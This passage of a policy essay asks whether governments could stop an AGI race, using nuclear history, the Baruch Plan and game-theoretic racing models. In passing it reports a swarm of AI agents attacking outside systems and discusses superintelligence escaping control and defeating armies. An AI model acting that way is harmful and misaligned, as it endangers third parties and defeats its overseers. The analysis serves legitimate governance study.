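# Could governments and international agencies prevent a race to build AGI when AI know-how is widely available?

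## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build it, and some people expect it to be followed by superintelligence, AI far better than the best people at nearly all such work. They fear dangers ranging from new biological weapons to systems that nobody can control. Researchers, politicians and some of the companies' founders have therefore asked whether governments or an international agency could hold the work back. A common answer is that nobody could, because the methods are published in papers and taught at universities, and the expected gains from building AGI first are too large for anyone to wait.

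The debate draws heavily on the history of nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects civil nuclear plants in states without nuclear weapons to check that no material goes into bombs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has proposed something similar for AI. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds nuclear comparisons throughout American AI policy, often used to support racing to build AI rather than controlling it. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to acquire advanced AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

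Written out, the case against control has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The know-how for building AI is public and widely taught.
2. A state or company that has the know-how can build AGI.
3. No government or agency could detect and stop every such project.
4. The gain from being first is so large that rivals will race for it.

Therefore nobody can prevent a race to build AGI.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made most of this argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the formula for powerful systems is so simple that they almost emerge by themselves from data and raw computation. If companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and nobody has a way to make them stop. Another argument is that governments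 are too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The arms-control scholars Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) write in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states and international organisations can design rules.

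The conclusion does not strictly need the premise that know-how is public. Two rivals who each worked out the methods in secret could race just as well. Publication matters because it might multiply the number of possible racers, and it does that only if know-how is enough to build AGI. (Know-how also includes more than papers and courses hold. Part of it is tacit knowledge, which passes between people through practice and which no manual contains.)

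Suppose building AGI requires both know-how and a scarce input, meaning something every project needs and few can supply. Fewer states and companies could then try to build it, and an agency could count and guard that input. There could still be a race, since it takes only two rivals.

The word "every" makes the premise about detection easy to defend, but it also makes the premise weak support for the conclusion. An agency that misses a small laboratory years behind the leaders may well still have stopped the race. To show that a race can't be prevented, one has to show that no agency could stop the *leading* projects, which is harder to establish.

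The conclusion requires only that rivals believe in a first-mover advantage, a gain from being first. They have some reason to. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* allows that superintelligence might override an enemy's cyber defences and disable its command systems. But a state races partly because it hopes to win and partly because it fears that another state will, and that fear depends on what it can see its rivals doing. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) says restraint is rational only when each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. He thinks a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The premises about detection and motive are therefore linked, because good verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others keep it,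 would remove some of the reason to race, while bad verification would add to it.

People who disagree about whether AGI can be stopped often have different goals in mind:

- **Stopping every project for ever.** An agency would have to find even a small covert project, one that a state or company hides in breach of an agreement, and it would have to go on finding them as chips got cheaper and methods more efficient.
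- **Stopping the leading projects.** This is a much shorter list. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, counts around five companies in the race, perhaps just two and at most a dozen.
- **Buying time.** Here success means a delay long enough to be useful, after which others may catch up.

Amodei has moved towards the last of these. He had called substantial slowing untenable, but by September 2026 he was asking for it, alarmed by how much AI was speeding up its own development and by an incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked outside systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing development without halting it, and thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it making the systems safe. Some objections that would defeat a permanent ban, such as the claim that a state is bound to copy the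 technology within a decade, do not apply to a plan to gain two years.

### What goes into a frontier model and into a nuclear weapon

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training sets their values. A computer predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, measures the error and adjusts the numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. It repeats this an enormous number of times. In later stages, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and training reinforces the attempts that score well.

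Building an AI model takes ideas, data and compute. The ideas are methods for arranging the model's network of parameters, adjusting it and choosing which tasks to set. Data are the text, code, images and exercises the model learns from. Compute is computing power, most of which comes from specialised chips in data centres. Engineers measure the compute used in a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. They often state a data centre's capacity in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. Amodei and the other founders of Anthropic were among the first to document the "scaling laws", the observation that models get predictably better at almost every measurable mental skill as developers add compute and training tasks.

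People can share ideas in papers or carry them in their heads, but compute is physical and has a narrow supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML. The weights of a finished model are a file, which anyone who obtains it can copy. Developers of open-weight models publish the file for anyone to download. Running a model still takes compute, and running millions of copies takes a lot.

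A nuclear weapon needs a design and fissile material, which can sustain a chain reaction fast enough to explode. In practice, that material is either enriched uranium or plutonium. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains the reaction, so a state has to turn uranium into a gas and run it through large plants of centrifuges or similar machines until the isotope makes up enough of it, usually about 90 per cent for a weapon. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. Reactors produce it from uranium, and a chemical plant then separates it from the spent fuel. Both routes take years and large installations, and both leave traces that inspectors can measure.

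Enriched uranium can't be copied the way a bomb design or an algorithm can. Much of the disagreement over comparing AGI to nuclear weapons is about whether advanced chips are similar enough to enriched uranium for the comparison to hold.

### Shulman and Armstrong's comparison

The argument is older than today's AI companies. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) describes it as the usual response to people who wanted to slow AI development through regulation, which was expected to fail because jurisdictions compete. Some who made the argument cited nuclear weapons as evidence, because they thought efforts to stop their spread had also failed.

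Two years later, in a 2011 extended abstract, Shulman and Armstrong compared the AI and nuclear races directly. They started from the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems able to do AI research design better successors, which design better ones still, so that progress accelerates sharply. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs years apart, in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. If even a few months separated the first intelligence explosions, the laggards could be many generations of technology behind, and the leader might be able to disarm rivals who had nuclear weapons. An accident during development could threaten everyone, while the benefits of being first would go to one party. Each racer would therefore have a reason to accept risks that fall mostly on others, and Shulman and Armstrong went on to model this situation mathematically.

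From this they concluded that states have *more* to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons. Another nuclear power is bad for other states, but they can tolerate it because deterrence is fairly stable and the existing powers protect their allies. But a state that develops AI capable of an intelligence explosion endangers all the others merely by developing it.

AI would also be harder to control than nuclear weapons. A bomb programme needs rare radioactive materials and large specialised equipment, which are easy to recognise, whereas AI research needs only skilled researchers and computing hardware. To verify an agreement, inspectors would have to watch scientists and computers throughout the territory of every member state, which Shulman and Armstrong call "incredibly intrusive". Sanctions can punish a country that breaks a nuclear agreement, but a country that secretly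 achieved an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to withstand them. AI is also dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and dangerous applications. Each advance brings large economic and humanitarian gains, which governments would be reluctant to give up to avoid a distant danger.

Shulman and Armstrong still saw some hope for agreement. They thought an outright ban would require strong evidence of very high near-term risk, but an agreement to develop AI more carefully and share the benefits looked more promising to them. They also suggested that if early AI systems gave some powers a decisive lead without causing a catastrophe, those systems might help enforce safety rules and allow the world to "go slow" on later steps.

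### Whether the nuclear comparison is apt

The paper's abstract lists computing hardware alongside skilled people as something any serious project could get. Fifteen years later, the disputed point is whether every such project has access to the hardware.

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, make the fullest case against comparing AI governance to nuclear non-proliferation. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. They think AI has no equivalent. Chips come closest, but smugglers have moved advanced ones into China, Chinese firms can learn in time to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. Export controls provide what they call a "window of time" but cannot stop the technology from spreading.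 They also doubt that AI has the all-or-nothing value of the bomb, since even the crudest nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. They concede that superintelligence might be an exception but regard it as an ambiguous and unproven idea.

Others reject the comparison with nuclear weapons because AI is mostly software. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, consider the IAEA's inspections a great success but useless as a model for AI, because they depend on materials that every nuclear bomb requires. Inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of fissile material, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds no equivalent for checking what an AI system can do. The political record is discouraging too. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, classes AGI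 with information technologies such as the internet and automation, on which states have managed at best informal cooperation. The binding treaties cover things like chemical weapons and nuclear fission, whose harms are obvious.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), the bluntest opponents of AI treaties, argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that China would cheat on any treaty and that verification is "almost impossible", because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign without any change an inspector could see. (They acknowledge that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this passage.) Yet they also consider chips and chipmaking tools real chokepoints, good for perhaps five to ten years, and want the United States to deny them to China on its own authority. Their alternative to a treaty therefore still assumes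 that AI has a scarce input.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) ranks the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have agreed not to have nuclear weapons, among the strongest precedents for governing advanced AI, provided that the thing governed is compute. The IAEA's core work, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes it, is to track all the nuclear material in a state's territory and check the accounts with seals, cameras and inspections. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), advanced chips would suit such a system because they are countable and expensive and come from few suppliers. The same paper lists limits to the comparison, including that chips are not radioactive, so border guards cannot detect them passively, and that controlling the chips used to train a model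 is too late once somebody has copied its weights.

Another objection is that the nuclear regime rested on a shared fear of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima, and that there is no similar agreement about the dangers of AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) replies that the key states already agree to a remarkable degree that frontier AI could threaten national security. They could still disagree about what to do about it.

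Part of the dispute is about the purpose of comparing AI with nuclear technology. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. Many of them borrow its concepts, use its failures as warnings, or cite its boldest proposals to show that governments once took such ideas seriously, rather than treating it as a template. Hatz points out that it is also useful to learn when a nuclear policy would fail for AI because the technologies differ.

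Niall Ferguson, a historian at the Hoover Institution, calls the analogy "admittedly imperfect" but uses it. Writing in June 2026, he saw two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between superpowers, with almost no regulation in either. The limits he lists are mainly physical and financial: data, computing power, chip factories, lithography machines, electricity, and capital markets that may have to raise up to $9 trillion in five years. He also lists know-how, in the form of elite engineers and data scientists who number only in the hundreds.

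Ferguson compares the American lead to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. He wants Washington and Beijing to use their joint dominance of advanced AI to agree on a non-proliferation regime for models as capable as Mythos, an Anthropic system that had found serious flaws in widely used software. Dodge and Hochberg think China favours arms control because it is behind and wants to slow the leader down. Ferguson also sees China as the weaker side but gives the opposite advice. He argues that China has good reason to negotiate now because it fears an American attack, whereas the Soviet Union put off arms limitation until it had caught up. The time for a deal may be short, since Ferguson cites an Anthropic estimate that open-source models and foreign programmes would match Mythos within six to eighteen months.

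## The race for the atomic bomb, the Baruch Plan and a model of racing

### The race against Germany

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered nuclear fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus and releases energy. He published the result almost immediately. Each split might also release enough neutrons to split further nuclei, starting a chain reaction. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) reports that Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of this independently within about a week. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had thought of a chain reaction in 1933, tried to persuade the others to keep quiet, but Joliot-Curie's team published its measurements in the spring of 1939. On 29 April German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and a secret project began in the war office immediately afterwards.

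The basic science of the bomb was therefore public before the war began. Germany, Britain, the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan all started programmes, but only the American one, which absorbed the British effort, produced a bomb during the war. The others mostly lacked the necessary industry and political commitment. Separating the useful isotope of uranium took about 60 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget, and at its peak the project employed about one American in a thousand. Japan's programme had about 100 researchers, and the Soviet programme had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943.

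The Americans were slow too. Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in August 1939, but a badly run committee with little money was then in charge of the work for about three years. Its head, Lyman Briggs, received a British report that was ahead of American theory and filed it away without showing it to the scientists. A physicist from the British programme had to fly over to find out why nobody had replied. Ord puts American spending at $15 million in the first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three.

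The fear of a German bomb peaked just as that acceleration began, as the historian Wellerstein (2015) shows in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who led the project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. Compton had no intelligence about German work. He assumed that German scientists were as good as his own and had noticed the same possibilities, and he was right about the physics. But at almost the same time, the Germans decided that building a bomb would take an immense effort that was beyond them and probably beyond anyone else. They stopped giving it priority and carried on with modest research into reactors.

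The Allies learned this gradually. By the end of 1943 British intelligence, which had a spy in a German scientific publishing house, had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. It found Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist, surprisingly easy to follow, and it saw no sign of large plants. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, was not satisfied and replied in January 1944 that somebody would first have to explain away the reports of German uranium stocks. The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told members of Congress in February 1944 that the United States was probably in a race, and by June he was telling them that it *had been* in one. In November Allied investigators following the troops captured papers in Strasbourg that showed Germany had no atomic weapons. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes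 Samuel Goudsmit, the investigators' scientific leader, recalling that this was eight months before the first American test.

Work continued anyway. Groves could always point to what the intelligence had not ruled out, and he found even a late German bomb so unacceptable that, as Wellerstein puts it, the uncertainty could justify nearly anything. Meanwhile, the project's purpose shifted from deterring Germany to attacking Japan, which had no bomb. Money probably mattered too. In gaseous diffusion, one of the main methods of separating uranium, 89 per cent of the cost went on building the plant, so finishing cost little compared with starting. Only Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, left because he thought his reason for being there had gone.

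So for roughly three years the United States raced a rival that had dropped out. This supports the claim that states race out of fear as much as hope, and it suggests that good information in 1942 might have removed the original motive. Information that comes late seems less likely to help. By the time the British had a fairly accurate picture, the American project had its own plants, staff and schedule, and it soon had another target.

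### The Baruch Plan

Some scientists foresaw a second race, with the Soviet Union, before the first was over. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviets about the bomb and negotiate international control. He failed to persuade them, but within two years a version of the idea was American policy. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study this period for lessons that might help people govern AI.

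The most detailed scheme came from a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. Oppenheimer led the consultants who wrote most of it. The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 started from the view that inspection would not be enough if states kept their own dangerous plants. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would:

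- own and operate all mining, refining and production of fissile raw materials;
- run its own reactors and do its own research, including research on weapons;
- supply states with "denatured" material for power stations, which it would license and inspect;
- spread its plants across many countries, so that if the system collapsed no single state would be left holding them all.

The United States would hand over its materials, plants and bombs in stages, with the bombs last. The report did not say when the country would stop making new bombs. It also said that denatured uranium could not be used in weapons, but no such material exists. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the scheme's enforcement relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment.

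Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the American proposal, wanted a tougher plan and was unwilling to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work. Williams (2005) recounts that he opened his speech to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946 by telling the delegates that they had to choose between "the quick and the dead". Baruch kept the Authority but gave mining and refining back to private companies, so the Authority would own or manage only activities that could threaten world security. He added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto action on atomic matters. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources, with nothing comparable required of the United States.

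The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with a plan that reversed the order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would set penalties under its own law, and the Security Council would supervise, with its permanent members keeping their veto. Only the United States had bombs to destroy, so it would have had to disarm before it could find out whether the Soviet Union was building any. When the commission voted on Baruch's plan in December 1946, ten members supported it and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was understood as a refusal.

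Baruch had spent much of the negotiation on the veto. Critics including Acheson and the commentator Walter Lippmann thought it hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty the only serious sanction would be war, and the others could go to war without a vote. The order of the plan's steps was a harder problem. Commerce secretary Henry Wallace observed that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the Americans decided whether to continue with the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto.

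The quarrel about steps reflected a difficulty that arms-control scholars call the transparency-security trade-off. Inspections thorough enough to reassure one side may reveal information that endangers the other. A survey of Soviet atomic sites would have reassured Washington, but it would also have given the United States a list of targets. Moscow had some reason to worry about that, since American generals were discussing preventive strikes and their planners had great trouble identifying what to bomb.

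Better diplomacy probably wouldn't have saved the plan. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb after August 1945, opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil, and did not seem to fear an arms race. Many American officials thought they would keep their monopoly for years and wanted the bomb to offset the Soviet army in Europe. Both governments were soon negotiating largely for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that success would have required very different circumstances, such as equal military strength, a less hostile relationship, or leaders much more worried about an arms race. They also warn that this is a single case and that one large shock could have changed the outcome.

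Zaidi and Dafoe list some differences that make AI look harder to control than the atom was in 1946. Verification is difficult, nothing like Hiroshima has happened with AI, private companies build it, and it is already worth a great deal to the economy. But they think today's great powers have more compatible economic systems than the United States and the Soviet Union had, and know more about each other. They are most surprised that the talks got as far as they did. Within a year of Hiroshima, the only state with the bomb had officially proposed giving it up to an international body, on terms that suited it. The case suggests that governments may seriously consider such a proposal, but gives little reason to expect them to agree.

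### What four years of monopoly were worth

The United States was the only country with the bomb until August 1949. If being first to a decisive weapon brings lasting dominance, one would expect to see it in this case.

To gain a first-mover advantage, the leader must get the technology, turn it into something usable, and use it or credibly threaten to, all before the others catch up and in a way that they cannot undo afterwards. The United States built the bomb first but had trouble with the later steps. It had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and it had problems assembling and delivering them. Secretary of State James Byrnes had expected the bomb to help in negotiations with the Soviets. When he found that it did not, he turned to international control instead.

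Several prominent people wanted the United States to use its monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. Generals Curtis LeMay and Carl Spaatz favoured force, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten war. Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why this never happened. The public was tired of war, and some officials thought an unprovoked attack was against American principles. The Soviet Union's plants were widely scattered, and American intelligence about them was poor. Even a successful strike would probably have started a general war in which the Soviet army occupied much of Europe. There also seemed to be no hurry. Houghton records a consensus that the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb was 1953, almost four years later than the actual date.

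The monopoly let the United States bomb Japan without fear of an atomic reply, and American planners believed that their bombs helped to deter an invasion of Western Europe, though nobody can show what Stalin would otherwise have done. But the monopoly did not bring lasting superiority or keep rivals from building their own bombs. The next American lead, with the hydrogen bomb, was shorter and lasted about three years.

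People who expect more from AGI can point to real differences. AI might help to build better AI and so set off an intelligence explosion, whereas a bomb does not help to build other bombs. AI might also help to find targets and design ways to strike them, both of which American planners lacked. The military value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can reliably retaliate, and nobody has identified a similar limit for AI.

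The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that very advanced AI could give a state a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate all others. But they doubt that being first would be enough. Suppose AI capability comes in numbered levels. A state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. The leader therefore needs a large gap, and its rivals have ways to close it. They can steal the model's weights, because AI companies' security is far too weak to keep out a determined state. They can train their own systems on the leader's outputs. If they're desperate, they can sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. A rapid intelligence explosion could open the gap before rivals managed to do any of this, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that it would also make the leader more likely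 to lose control of its own AI, in which case no state would have the advantage.

This weakens the premise without refuting it, because security might improve, perhaps with help from AI, and nobody knows how fast an intelligence explosion would be. It shows that the gain from being first depends on the size of the lead and on whether rivals can copy or interrupt the work. In the 1940s the United States had neither a large enough lead nor enough security to protect its work, and Soviet spies had been inside the Manhattan Project.

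### Racing to the Precipice

A lead can also affect how carefully the leader behaves. Shulman and Armstrong worked that out in a model with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The model has these parts:

- **Capability.** Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*.
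- **Safety.** Each team chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins.
- **Disaster.** The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- **Payoffs and enmity.** A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If another team's AI works it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At enmity 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at enmity 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

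The teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone.

The case of two teams that know each other's capability can be solved with a little algebra. Call the leader's advantage in capability its lead, *L*, and suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. The follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *L*. It compares two payoffs:

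- If it lets the leader win, the AI works with probability *s* and is worth 1 − *e* to the follower, so it expects *s*(1 − *e*).
- If it overtakes, its own AI works with a probability of about *s* − *L* and is worth 1, so it expects about *s* − *L*.

Overtaking pays if *s* − *L* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *L*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it goes right up to that limit and chooses *s* = *L*/*e*, or 1 if the fraction is larger than 1. This is the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give. For a lead of 0.2 it yields:

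| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Follower's payoff if it lets the leader win | Follower's payoff if it overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The last two columns are equal in every row, which confirms that the follower would gain nothing by overtaking. The stronger team wins every time, and it takes large risks only because a hostile rival is close behind.

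More teams usually make things worse, because the gap between the best two tends to shrink. More information also makes things worse, which surprised the authors. Take two teams with enmity 1 and a maximum capability of 2. The paper's formulas give no risk of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability, including its own. The risk is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent if everyone knows everything. With five teams the figures are 60, 67 and 67 per cent. A team that knows a rival is right behind it has a definite reason to cut corners, whereas a team in the dark is weighing a small gain in its chance of winning against a certain increase in danger. (There are exceptions. When enmity and the range of capability are both low, for instance, full public information can be safer than private information.)

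An international agency could try to change several of these quantities. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims, and reducing the number of teams by encouraging them to merge. They see less scope for changing *μ*, which depends mostly on the technology. The formula can also represent measures that widen the lead, such as denying chips to the follower. At enmity 0.5, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8. But if the measure angers the follower so much that enmity rises to 1, safety falls back to 0.4.

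An agency could also require both teams to adopt complete safety. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the same team would still win, because both would slow down equally. The rule would raise the leader's expected payoff from 0.4 to 1 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.5, so both should welcome it. But the follower would still be tempted to cheat. By cutting its safety to just under 0.8, it would win the race and expect about 0.8 instead of 0.5, so the agency would have to threaten an expected penalty of more than 0.3. If enmity were 1, the follower would gain nothing from the rule and could gain 0.8 by breaking it. Hostile rivals therefore have less reason to sign an agreement, and deterring them from breaking it takes a larger penalty.

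The model's result about information seems to conflict with the wartime story, in which the Americans pressed on because they knew little about the German programme. But teams in the model are already in the race and can't leave it, while Compton and his colleagues were deciding how much effort to put in. The useful information for an agency is whether rivals are taking precautions or have stopped, but publishing exactly how close each one is to AGI could do harm.

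The model has only one round, assumes that all the teams are equally hostile to each other, and doesn't let any team decline to build. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that it also assumes a disaster would hit every team equally. That assumption fits the loss of control over a superintelligence better than it fits a smaller accident, which might mostly harm the careless team.

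### Whether the leader should race at all

Two more recent papers argue that a state should not enter the race, even if it expects to win. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept, for the sake of argument, the racers' main assumptions that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage to the first state that builds it, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. They derive three dangers from these assumptions.

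The first danger is war. If the United States were about to gain the power to disarm China and Russia, they would have strong reason to attack its data centres before it finished. It could avoid an attack in only three cases. Its rivals might not understand what was coming, but then it would have nobody to race against. It might keep the project secret, but a project that large would be very hard to hide. Or its rivals might think they could win themselves, but then the race would be too close to leave spare time for safety. The second danger is loss of control. Superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew very fast, which is also when methods of control are most likely to fail, and by assumption the escaped system could defeat national armies. The third danger is that whoever controlled such a system could overpower the rest of their own country, even though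 the project is meant to defend democracy.

The dispute between racers and their critics can be put as a choice between two games. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and both end up worse off. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too, and races only if it expects the other to. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is a trust dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the same view in stages, starting with payoffs that a supporter of racing would accept and changing them as their argument goes on. Both papers use numbers only to rank the outcomes. Still, the numbers imply how sure a state must be that its rival will hold back before it makes sense to hold back too:

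| Version of the game | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | How sure a state must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum: the racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Never enough |
| after counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Never enough |
| after doubting the advantage of winning | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Certain |
| after adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | More than 33% |
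| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | More than 11% |

The last column shows that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument depends on its final step, the claim that cooperation would bring large benefits of its own, such as shared safety research and rules that penalize recklessness. They spend much of their paper on the dangers of racing, which include misuse, preventive war, gradual loss of human influence and a weakening of nuclear deterrence. They also argue that a race leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability and makes it harder to stop when tests find a problem. But lowering the payoff when *both* states race doesn't make it any less tempting to race alone. Even after they cast doubt on the prize for winning, a state that is slightly unsure of its rival still does better by racing. Only the added benefits of cooperation change that. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum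 say they can't assess in the paper how likely such cooperation is.

Katzke and Futerman reach this conclusion more quickly because they also apply the dangers to a state that races alone. Such a state may still be attacked, lose control of its AI or lose its democracy, so they rate winning the race only a little better than a race between two states. If they are right, verification can be far from perfect. They think that data centres of the necessary size would be easy to see, and that mutual awareness of the danger might be enough to enforce an agreement, though they admit that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would make verification harder.

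Much then depends on what leaders believe. The nuclear race after 1945 was very dangerous for both sides, and a wise observer might well have called it a trust dilemma. But Stalin was not much afraid of it, and many Americans expected to stay ahead. Neither government acted as if mutual restraint was worth 10 and racing alone only 2. The assumption that states are well informed, which was false in 1946, matters more here than the assumption that they are rational.

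Katzke and Futerman give an example in which even a cautious and well-informed state would race. The United States is close to superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will go ahead if it stops, which it regards as equally bad, so it builds. Arguments about how terrible the disaster would be do not help, because both options risk an equally bad outcome. An agreement would help if it reduced the chance of China going ahead to below 10 per cent, which is much easier than eliminating it.

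*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends this reasoning into a general argument against relying on fear. Usually, the worse a mistake would be, the stronger the reason to wait. But if the winner gains a great deal and a catastrophe would harm everyone, a player who comes second misses the gains and is still exposed to the catastrophe. In the paper's model, players therefore race however large the catastrophe is, just as they would if there were no risk.

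There are other serious arguments for racing. People who want to build AGI quickly expect it to cure diseases and raise living standards, so they think delay would mean more deaths. Some safety research may need advanced systems, both to study and to use as researchers. A dictatorship that gained a decisive advantage might keep it permanently. In Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make relations between the powers more stable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that frontier systems may help safety research, but reply that addressing many of the dangers requires laws, treaties and institutions, which faster technical progress does not speed up.

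They take no position on whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race whatever happens. They consider that case unrealistic, because no rival is certain to race and a state's own restraint makes its rival less likely to. They add that in 2025 the world was not yet in a real AGI race, citing low government spending, the movement of researchers between countries and the number of open-weight models. That evidence is now dated, and by June 2026 Ferguson already saw both companies and superpowers racing. The argument that racing would provoke a rival is weaker once the rival has started, though a state may still be able to persuade it to stop. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, think self-interest could still lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

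Both papers define a race as a contest for decisive advantage. Companies may hurry even if they don't believe such an advantage is possible, because they want to win customers and investors, and a government may support them to promote growth or ordinary military strength. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum exclude this kind of competition from their definition of racing. Katzke and Futerman think that arms control for AI in general would probably fail, and hope instead for an agreement that covers only superintelligence. Such an agreement requires somebody to determine where ordinary development ends and a superintelligence project begins, early enough for companies competing over ordinary products to stop before that point.

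## The Nth Country Experiment: designing a nuclear bomb from public sources

In the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, more teams usually mean more danger. American officials had the same worry about the bomb. After France tested one in 1960 and became the fourth nuclear power, analysts began discussing the "Nth country problem", where N stood for however many states might follow. In 1963 President Kennedy warned of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The number would depend partly on how hard it was to design a bomb without access to secrets. In the spring of 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, one of the two American laboratories that designed nuclear weapons, began an experiment to find out.

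### Three physicists and the open literature

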